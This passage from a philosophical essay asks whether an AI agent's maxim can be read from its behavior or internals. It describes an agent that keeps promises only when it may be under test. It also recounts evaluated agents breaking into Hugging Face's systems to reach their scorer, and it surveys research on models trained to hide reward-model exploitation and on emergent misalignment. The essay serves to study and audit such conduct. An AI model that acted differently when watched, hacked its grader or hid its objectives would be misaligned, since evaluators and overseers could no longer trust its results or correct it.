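The honest maxim passes the universal law test, since promises would work if everyone kept them. The profit maxim fails because if everyone broke promises whenever doing so was profitable, nobody would rely on a promise in those cases, and the agent could no longer profit by breaking one.

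The profit maxim is impermissible because of what it prescribes in cases missing from the record. If it prescribed only keeping promises for profit when that pays, and left other cases open, it would be as permissible as the prudent shopkeeper's. So a company can use either maxim to forecast next month's deliveries under the same conditions, but it can't tell from these 100 cases whether its agent acts on a permissible one.

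### Twenty cases where breaking a promise would pay

Testers now add 20 cases in which a better-paid job comes up and the customer is away, so the customer would never learn that the parcel arrived a day late. Under the honest maxim, the probability that the agent keeps its promise is 0.95 in each case, which allows for some mistakes, while under the profit maxim it is 0.10. The agent keeps 18 of the 20 promises.

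The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result under the honest maxim divided by its probability under the profit maxim:

(0.95¹⁸ × 0.05²) / (0.10¹⁸ × 0.90²) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵

The first 100 cases don't change this ratio, because keeping the promise was equally probable under both maxims. Someone who had thought the profit maxim a billion times more likely than the honest one should now think the honest maxim about a million times more likely. The two broken promises fit the honest maxim reasonably well, since an agent that keeps 95% of its promises will break at least two out of 20 about a quarter of the time.

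But the ratio holds only if the agent realized the customers would never find out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 20 cases shared a flaw that made the agent expect customers to find out. With that flaw, an agent with the profit maxim would also have kept its promises, so the 1% chance lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.2 × 10¹⁵ to about 100. More cases with the same possible flaw would not raise the ratio, so testers would learn more from a few cases of a different kind.

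A third maxim is "I keep promises whenever I may be under test". It doesn't cover other cases, so to make it a real rival we have to add that the agent otherwise keeps promises only if doing so benefits it. If the agent thought that each of the 20 cases might be a test, this maxim fits them as well as the honest one does.

| Maxim | Probability of keeping a promise in the 20 new cases | Universal law test |
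|---|---|---|
| Honest: I keep my promises | 0.95 | Passes |
| Profit: I keep promises only when it pays | 0.10 | Fails |
| Test: I keep promises whenever I may be under test, and otherwise only when it pays | 0.95 | Fails |

The likelihood ratio between the honest maxim and the test maxim is 1, so the 120 cases together give no reason to prefer one over the other. A measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness could not distinguish them using these cases either.

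Someone could defend the test maxim against any result by insisting that whenever the agent kept a promise, it must have suspected a test. The maxim would then be unfalsifiable. To make it falsifiable, its defender has to say in advance what the agent treats as a sign of a test, such as a customer name that looks invented. Testers can then put that sign into some cases and leave it out of others. However, the agent might be responding to a sign that nobody has thought of, in which case these trials would wrongly favor the honest maxim.

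### Splitting behavior into wants and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of cases would single out one maxim, even for an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but their proof applies to anything with a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation. They explain a policy in two parts. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including its biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

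For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So we could say that the delivery agent wants to keep its promises, break them, or see as many red vans as possible on the road, and in each case explain its behavior by some kind of incompetence.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would take seriously, which they call degenerate. Here they are with a sensible pair for comparison:

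| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What this implies about the delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| To keep its promises | Sensibly, with a few mistakes | It meant to keep all 120 promises and slipped twice |
| Nothing | It follows its policy regardless | It has no ends at all |
| To do exactly what it does | It always picks the action with the highest reward | It is perfectly rational and wanted to break those two promises |
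| Not to do what it does | It always picks the action with the lowest reward | It is perfectly irrational and dislikes everything it does |

As the last row illustrates, reversing both what an agent wants and how it chooses leaves its behavior unchanged. An agent that sensibly tries to keep its promises acts exactly like one that wants to break them and always picks the worst means of doing so. The second agent's maxim would fail the universal law test, even though the agent never manages to act as it wants.

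Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of a policy, if we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. And a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so they are not much more complex than the policy. Reversing a sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

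They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what these people wanted would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seemed larger for chocolate than for wine.

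This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such contrived languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

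### More specific goals and unknown beliefs

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard raise a problem that remains even if we assume the agent is rational. We can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition. A tennis player who wants to win a match might want to win it by a certain margin or in a certain time. A mouse that runs towards some cheese might want that piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. The delivery agent might keep all promises, only those to paying customers, or only written ones. Any condition that held in all 120 cases gives us another maxim that fits them. Testers can vary these conditions one at a time, but they can never test them all.

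Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because such measures show only how well a certain kind of model fits a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar argument. Nearly anything with inputs and outputs can be understood as having a goal, and even a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, and the paper argues that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

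That seems too strong when we have a definite question to answer. To apply the universal law test, we need to know whether the agent keeps promises that are to its disadvantage, but not whether its maxim mentions the weight of the parcel, if it treats every weight alike. So testers can concentrate on conditions that would change the verdict, though they still have to find out which maxim the agent has.

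Even when we know exactly what an agent wants, its behavior may not show what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent has a model of the world and always chooses the option its model predicts will do best by a known standard. The paper also assumes that the model is right about the effects of each choice in the conditions where the agent has been observed.

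Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Treatment A works for two patients in five and treatment B for three in five, so the system prescribes B. It then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a certain level. The example gives two models of how the disease, the treatments and blood pressure are related. Both agree with all the earlier results, but they disagree about the new patients:

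| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

We can't determine from the system's earlier behavior which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will now choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behavior rules out a choice after a change of this kind. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any choice.

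They also ask whether behavior can show that an agent "intends" to be fair. By their definition, an agent intends to be fair if, according to its own model, its decisions would have turned out equally well had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that outside observers can never establish that an agent intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is even close to fair.

These theorems assume we know the agent's goal. If the agent has instead learned a substitute goal, and we don't know how it relates to the goal we can measure, we can't use its past behavior to narrow down what it will choose in new conditions. If we know that the two goals usually go together, we can still narrow down its choices, but less precisely.

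This makes the 20 cases harder to interpret, since the same choice can come from different combinations of beliefs and ends. An agent with the profit maxim might keep all its promises because it greatly overestimates the chance that customers would discover a broken one. An honest agent might deliver a day late because it wrongly believes the customer has agreed to the delay. Ascribing a maxim therefore also requires evidence of what the agent believes about its circumstances.

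### What an interpretationist can reply

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, presents underdetermination as a dilemma. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit an AI agent equally well, there may be no unique correct set. We must then either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

The problem is much older than today's AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* starts with W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no uniquely correct way to determine what another person means and believes, and follows the idea through Donald Davidson and David Lewis to Dennett. Interpretationists have replies, but those replies must achieve more here than they do for prediction, because they have to yield a single moral verdict.

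An interpretationist can first count what the agent *would* do, as well as what it has done. The honest maxim and the test maxim predict different behavior when the agent is certain that nobody is testing it. If it would break its promises then, it has the test maxim, even if no tester ever sets up such a case. This reply rules out many rivals that happen to fit a short record.

But suppose that the agent can never be certain that it isn't being tested. It would then keep every promise whichever of the two maxims it had, and an interpretationist would have to say that the two don't differ. This may not matter for permissibility. If everyone always thought that they might be under test, everyone would keep their promises, so the test maxim would no longer fail when universalized. Like the prudent shopkeeper's maxim, it would be permissible but without moral worth. But a Kantian who wants to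 know whether the agent deserves credit would still have no answer. Counterfactuals also cannot rule out an agent that wants to break its promises and always fails, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already takes into account everything the agent would do.

The length of an English sentence is a poor guide to how likely it is to be true, so the honest maxim gains little support from being shorter than any version of its rival. At eight bits a character, "I keep my promises" takes 144 bits and "I keep promises whenever I may be under test" takes 352. A standard way to formalize Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit. That would make the honest maxim more than 10⁶² times as likely as its rival before anyone had seen a delivery, and overturning this would take an absurd amount of evidence. The odds would be quite different in a language with one short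 word for "may be under test".

A maxim that is easy to state may also not be easy for a network to learn. If graders checked every promise during training, the network could have learned to respond to signs of grading instead of to promises. Preferring the simpler maxim is more useful when its rival has a long list of exceptions.

Davidson's principle of charity adds a different kind of constraint. Much like the intentional stance, it requires interpreters to assume that people are mostly rational and that most of their beliefs are true. This rules out an agent that wants to break its promises and always chooses the worst means, but not a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does, including breaking those two promises. To exclude the second agent, interpreters also need to assume something about what agents generally want. With people, they can start from basic needs.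 With a network, the best starting point is probably what its training rewarded, but graders who checked every promise would have equally rewarded an honest agent and one that was trying to pass their checks.

Charity also doesn't favor honesty over profit, because a rational agent could pursue either. An interpreter could extend charity to presume that agents are honest until something suggests otherwise. That may be a decent way to treat people, but it would assume the honest maxim without evidence for it.

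Finally, an interpretationist can accept some indeterminacy, as Dennett does, and look for a verdict that holds despite it. If every maxim that fits the agent's behavior passes the universal law test, we can call its action permissible. If they all fail, we can call it impermissible. If some pass and others fail, even when we count everything the agent would do, the agent has no determinate maxim to test. Kantians would find this hard to accept about a person, who is supposed to be responsible for acting on one particular maxim, but it is easier to accept about a network, since we have no prior guarantee that a network has a maxim.

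### The same problem inside the network

A realist will say this is why we should look inside the network. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this advice but also shows its limits. A woman is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. He can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing with great confidence. She matches his bet to see his cards. She may want money and expect to win because her hand is so good, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he looks so confident. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to match the bet.

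Armstrong and Mindermann then write a short program for each version of the player:

- The player who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and matches the bet if it is above a half.
- The player who wants Bob estimates her chance of winning from his behavior, and matches the bet if it is below a half.

Anyone who can read the program can see whether she relies on the cards or on Bob's behavior, and could confirm this by changing one input while keeping the other fixed. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we can read her goal from the program only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number in the second program is really her estimated chance of *losing*. Then the same program belongs to a player who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing.

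We could check over many hands whether this number is higher when she wins or when she loses. That would work if her estimates were good, but if she consistently misjudged Bob, we would mistake her for a player with the opposite goal. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal again, except that it now affects the content of an internal state.

The realist has to choose between the same two rival maxims as the interpretationist. Suppose researchers find a state in the delivery agent that is active whenever it has made a promise, and that makes it keep the promise. If graders checked every promise during training, this state might mean "I have promised to do this", which fits the honest maxim, or "someone will check whether I do this", which fits the test maxim. The state would have carried both pieces of information equally well, and training would have rewarded the agent for acting on either.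 Fodor's disjunction problem, whether the frog's state means "fly" or "fly or bee", concerns the same kind of uncertainty.

Researchers could present the agent with promises that nobody will check. If the state stays active, it may represent promises. But representations can be wrong, so the state could instead be falsely representing that someone will check. Fodor's own solution is to ask whether a state's response to one thing depends on its response to another, which suggests a further experiment. Researchers could train the agent to ignore signs of checking, then test whether the state still responds to promises. If it does, that would be evidence for the honest reading, although retraining may have changed what the state means.

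The same difficulty arises when researchers label features. They often look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a description that fits them. They may then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. This is close to applying Dennett's method to one small part of a network. If every input that activates a feature contains both a promise and a deadline, the labels "promise" and "deadline" fit equally well. A maxim made up of several such labels is less certain than any one of them. If three labels each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 51%.

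Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion from a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the probes may have missed a difference that was there, and the experiment did not examine the networks' activations. The result is a reason not to expect one recognizable pattern for a goal across all networks, but it gives little reason to deny that a state in one particular network has a definite content.

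Internal evidence still helps, because an explanation must then fit the processing as well as the behavior. This rules out a giant look-up table, for instance. It is still difficult to distinguish rival contents that training always rewarded together, as it did with promises and checks in this example.

### Rival motives in a real incident

This uncertainty arose in a recent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used an AI classifier to analyze the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifier labeled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the program that would score their work, and roughly 30% as mainly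 seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents' written reasoning gives more evidence of their motives than we have for a merchant who keeps his thoughts to himself, but the classifier still had to interpret it. Most of the agents showed signs of both motives, so asking for the main one may have forced a choice that the reasoning didn't settle.

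We can judge whether the attack was permissible without settling whether the agents were after the scorer or the solutions, because the maxim fails in both cases. If everyone broke into other people's systems whenever this might help them pass a test, nobody would trust the results, and there would be no point in passing tests that way.

METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and joined in the broad hope of finding something useful to share. Ascribing a precise end to one of these agents would add detail that was in neither its conduct nor its reasoning.

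## Evidence of goals represented inside networks

A network that pursues something usually needs information about it, and researchers have found such information in several networks. But a network can have information about something without having it as a goal. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes, so a finding might show that a network has a concept of an outcome, represents a fact about it, or has it as an aim. The finding might also show just a trait, such as sycophancy, and of these four only an aim could be the end in a maxim.

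### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal in both the behavior and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received each maze as a grid of text symbols, with A marking its own position, G the goal and # a wall. Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. It did worse in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

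Some mazes contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way to G, the model had to fetch a key first, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

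The model did not ignore useless keys, as it would have if it fetched keys only to open doors. It also left the key behind in 83% of runs when the door was gone, which it would not have done if it wanted keys for their own sake.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The predictions for all the squares together formed a map of the maze. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% of squares right in 11×11 mazes. A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% right across all sizes, so the activations contained the information, but in a more complicated form than a linear probe can read.

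The second probe identified the goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, but it also labeled neighboring squares as the goal. Even in the largest mazes, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal. It was much worse at finding walls than at finding the goal.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves would have been the best available if this map were correct. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% made sense on the map. We would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but is slightly wrong about where things are.

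The map, however, is an incomplete record of what the model represented. The real maze predicted about 87% of the model's moves, somewhat more than the map did. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right in the real maze, so many of the map's errors probably came from the probe rather than the model. Some of the model's mistakes would also fit the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

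After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. A decoder identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the maze to choosing a move.

Finally, they tested whether the model used this information. They moved either the model or the goal to another square, so that the correct move changed, and patched activations from one version of the maze into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it when they patched either the text that showed the maze or the last position before the answer. In 144 control cases where the correct move was the same in both versions, the model's move did not change.

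Patching every layer confirms that the model's move depends on the maze, but it does not show that the move depends on the particular activity the probe was reading. Replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the maze is much like giving it the other maze, and replacing everything at the last position before the answer is much like replacing the answer.

### Knowing where the goal is

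Even if the map guided the model's moves, that would not be enough to show that the model aimed to reach G. A model instructed to avoid G would also need to know where G was, as would one that only had to describe the maze. The probe might produce the same map for all three models.

Moving the goal square does not separate these cases either, because it changes where the model should represent G but leaves the instruction to reach G the same. A better test would keep the maze and change the instruction from reaching G to avoiding it. If the map stayed the same while the moves reversed, the map would be something like a belief about where G is. Whatever in the network changed with the instruction would then be a candidate for the aim.

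Mini, Grietzer and colleagues encountered a similar ambiguity in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a much simpler network, which other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly redirect the network to a place they chose.

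This may have changed the network's goal, as people often say, but it may equally have left the goal of reaching the cheese intact and given the network a false belief about where the cheese was. The difference would matter in an agent that could use the cheese's location for several purposes, such as guarding it or warning others about it. If a network uses the location only to go there, the same state functions as both a belief and a desire, and there may be no fact about which of them the researchers changed.

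This is a problem for a representational realist who wants a separate intention, but less so for the common-cause view, since the channels influence the network's route in many different mazes. Defenders of that view would still need to explain why the network's maxim is about cheese rather than whatever activates those channels.

### Representing which things go together

The concepts of fair prices and a good name can make up two different maxims, depending on which is the means and which is the end. Researchers use the term *binding* for how a network keeps track of which concepts belong together.

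Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, extract whole propositions from a model's activations. Suppose the input is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Ordinary probes can detect the two names and the two jobs. To match each name with its job, Feng and colleagues identified a "binding subspace" of the activations, where "Greg" is more similar to "nurse" than to "physicist". Their probes combine the two steps and output WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

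In three situations, including one where misleading text in the prompt affected the model's answer and one where gender bias did, the propositions the probes decoded were faithful to the text but the answer was not. A model's output can therefore be a poor guide to what it represents, and so could a maxim that it states when asked.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) later examined how binding works. They gave two language models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, longer passages in which each person or thing had several properties. A passage might say where a table and a brush were each made and designed. In the models' middle layers, the answers formed a rough grid, with one direction for the object and another for the relation. If the brush was designed in France, "France" would occupy the cell for the brush and "designed in".

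This study also showed that the models used the grid, which a probe alone would not show. When Dai and colleagues shifted the activity from one row or column to the next, the correct answer became less likely and the answer from the neighboring cell became more likely. Disturbing the grid reduced the models' accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether a monitor could detect such bindings in the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of a model's activity that researchers can translate directly into words. A list of words would not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". So they gave three models sentences in which, for example, either a doctor treated a nurse or a nurse treated a doctor, and trained probes to identify who treated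 whom.

| What the probe read at the end of the sentence | Accuracy across the three models (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| All the activity | 97.5–98.9% |
| The workspace alone | 57.3–58.7% |
| A random part of the activity, equally large | 58.9–64.3% |

The models represented who did what, but the workspace carried less of this information than a random part of the same size. Pushing the workspace along a fitted direction sometimes changed the models' answers about roles, but it changed which person the model had bound to which role no more than control pushes did. This null result is weak evidence, because a separate check on whether the edits were strong enough failed in all three models. In one model, however, removing the most active part of the workspace damaged binding, and accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%.

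Despite their high scores in the first row, the probes may not have found a general representation of "the one who acts". When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on sentences about doctors, nurses, teachers and students and then tested it on drivers and passengers, it did worse than chance at the end of the sentence, even with access to all the activity.

These studies make it more plausible that a language model could represent the parts of a maxim in the right arrangement. But the models represented facts from a text they had just read, which is closer to believing than to intending. The relations were also simple, such as where someone works or who treated whom. To adopt fair prices as a means to a good reputation, and not the reverse, a network has to represent that the prices are *for the sake of* the reputation.

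### Features that change a model's character

Some features affect behavior across many subjects, which makes them look more like the single cause that the common-cause view requires. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) further trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on incorrect advice in one narrow area such as health, law or car maintenance. The copies also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

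Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten of them strongly affected its misconduct, and the most effective was what they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the retrained copies behave better. Retraining a misaligned copy on a few hundred good answers also restored its behavior, even when those answers had nothing to do with ethics.

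Changing one feature altered the model's conduct on many subjects, and so did a small amount of retraining. Neither result would be likely if each copy had learned a separate bad habit for each subject. By the tests for distinguishing one factor from fifty habits, the conduct seems to come from one factor, or a few.

There is probably more than one persona feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that was less active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%. The misconduct might therefore come from the presence of one character, the absence of another, or both.

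Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, whose weights are public. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

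Researchers can also start with a trait and look for its direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this, called persona vectors, in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. Given a plain-language description of a trait, such as "sycophantic", the method averages a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the vector to see whether further training is changing the model's character.

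Chalmers's point that a sycophancy feature may mark only a trait applies to all these features. The toxic persona feature makes harmful answers more likely, but that is consistent with several ends. The model might aim to harm the person asking, to shock them, or to write what a villain would say. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained to give bad answers produced text about playing a "bad boy" or "edgy" character, which fits the third possibility best. But a villain in a story also has aims, and we cannot tell from the feature which of them, if any, the model has taken on.

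A trait and an aim should lead to different behavior when the usual way of achieving the aim stops working. A model that aims to please its users should stop flattering those who dislike flattery and please them some other way, while a model that merely has a flattering manner may flatter them anyway. Steering a feature and measuring the amount of flattery does not test for this difference.

### Objectives that researchers planted

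A represented aim is easier to recognize if we know in advance what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams identified it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

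This shows that internal features can help people discover what a model is disposed to do. But Marks and colleagues taught the model about the flaws partly through documents that described them. A model that had only read the documents would also need concepts of the flaws. An active feature for a flaw could therefore reflect knowledge of it, an aim of exploiting it, or both.

Features were less helpful in a larger test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model. Sparse autoencoders helped little, while the best tool, which generated varied text for the model to complete, raised the success rate to 58%.

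This doesn't show that the models lacked internal representations of what they were doing, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes had useful evidence and failed to use it. Training a behavior into a model also doesn't guarantee that the behavior becomes one of the model's aims. The trainers know which answers they rewarded, but not whether a model that speaks against AI regulation is trying to prevent it or just says such things when the subject comes up.

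### Wanting, believing and mentioning

Three experiments from 2026 provide ways to separate a network's aims from its other states. The simplest way is to distinguish mentioning something from representing it as true. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects end up in different boxes. One set of probes predicts which objects the text has mentioned, and another predicts the final contents of each box. In one example, the text mentions a jar that ends up in none of the boxes, so the two sets of probes should give different answers about it. Researchers could test for ends in the same way, using texts in which an agent considers an end and rejects it. If a probe responds equally to the rejected end and the adopted one, it is detecting only the topic.

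Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separated beliefs from preferences in GPT-OSS-20B, using a single maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences by finding the state values that best explained its moves.

Okcu and colleagues then measured the belief–action gap, which is how much expected value a model loses by not making the best move given its beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns an 80% probability to being in a place where going up is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, and a 20% probability to being in a place where these values are reversed. Going up then has an expected value of 0.8 and going left has 0.2, so the gap for going left is 0.6. Going up would still be worth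 0.2 less than what the model could get if its location were certain, and this second loss comes from uncertainty.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average belief–action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. So reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its preferences without reducing its uncertainty about the maze. However, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the gap may have fallen partly because the values were estimated better after reasoning.

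Okcu and colleagues got clearer results by interrupting the reasoning at many points and making the model choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 near the end. This probability also rose before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a decision, so the preference did not come only from what the model had already written. In half of the cases, the model had settled on its move by about halfway through its reasoning.

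The model's preferred move could also change while its reports about the maze stayed the same. Of the 682 recorded changes of preferred move where the model was also asked about its surroundings, only 14 came with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into the wall anyway.

When Okcu and colleagues changed a model's written reasoning, its preferred move usually changed too. Adding a sentence in favor of the second-choice move switched the model's choice every time the model was less than 70% confident, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% confident. Editing the activations was far less effective. The researchers could use a probe to measure how decided the model was from its activations, but steering them towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often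 than steering in a random direction.

These preferences are about the next move, though, and a maxim also includes the end the move serves. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for more general preferences. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B thousands of pairs of tasks, let each model choose which task in a pair to do, and used the choices to score how much it favored each task. A linear probe then predicted the scores of new tasks from the models' activations, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers call the direction the probe found a preference vector.

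Such a probe might only be detecting the subject of a task, such as mathematics or violence. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and instructed Gemma to play an evil character. The vector normally scored harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones, but under the evil character it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text still scored the harmless tasks higher. The preference vector therefore seems to track how much the model favors a task in its current role, not just the task's subject.

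The vector also affected Gemma's choices. The probability that Gemma chose the first of two tasks ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on whether the vector was added to that task's words and subtracted from the other's, or the reverse. A random direction had no effect. None of the methods tried in Qwen produced a comparable change, so there is good evidence that the vector drives choices only for Gemma.

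Gilg and colleagues report two other results that make the vector hard to interpret as an aim. The vector gave true statements higher scores than false ones in both models. This may be because the models prefer to say true things, or because the vector mixes wanting something with accepting it as true. The vector from the default assistant also steered the choices of other characters, and strengthening it made the evil character more evil.

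An aim to help people could not also be an aim to harm them, so the vector seems to represent how favorably the model regards an option, whatever its current character favors. This is close to what Kant called an incentive, but the vector does not specify what the agent takes to be good about the option. Both of Kant's merchants would score the fair price highly, though for different reasons.

### Concept, proposition, trait or aim

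The table classifies each finding by the most that its evidence supports.

| Finding | What it is evidence of | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B's map of the maze | Proposition | It shows where the goal is, which a model avoiding the goal would also represent |
| GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys | Trait | The evidence is only behavioral, and the model usually ignores the key when fetching it means a detour |
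| Channels that track cheese | Proposition or aim | The network uses the location only to go there, so the two may not be distinct |
| Bindings such as "Greg is a nurse" | Proposition | The model represents a fact from a text |
| Words read from the workspace | Concept | They leave out who does what to whom |
| Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature | Trait | They change conduct on many subjects, but fit several different ends |
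| Features that helped to reveal a hidden objective | Concept | A model could have them just from reading about the objective |
| GPT-OSS-20B's preference for a move | Aim, limited to the next move | It forms before the reasoning mentions a decision and can change while reported beliefs stay the same |
| Gemma's preference vector | Aim, in part | It tracks and changes what the model favors, but doesn't show for what end |

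## Evidence of planning inside networks

Gemma's preference vector tracks what the model favors, but an agent can favor something without deciding to do it. Studies of planning examine something closer to intention, because plans serve several of the functions that philosophers attribute to intentions.

### What an intention does

The American philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of intention as planning. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejected the idea that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires, pointing out that people often settle in advance what they will do. In a later book, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. One of his examples is an intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. According to Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, such a plan does four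 things:

- **It settles a question.** The traveler stops considering whether to stay until Monday.
- **It poses a problem of means.** The traveler now has to work out how to get to the airport.
- **It filters the solutions.** A lift that leaves on Monday morning is no use.
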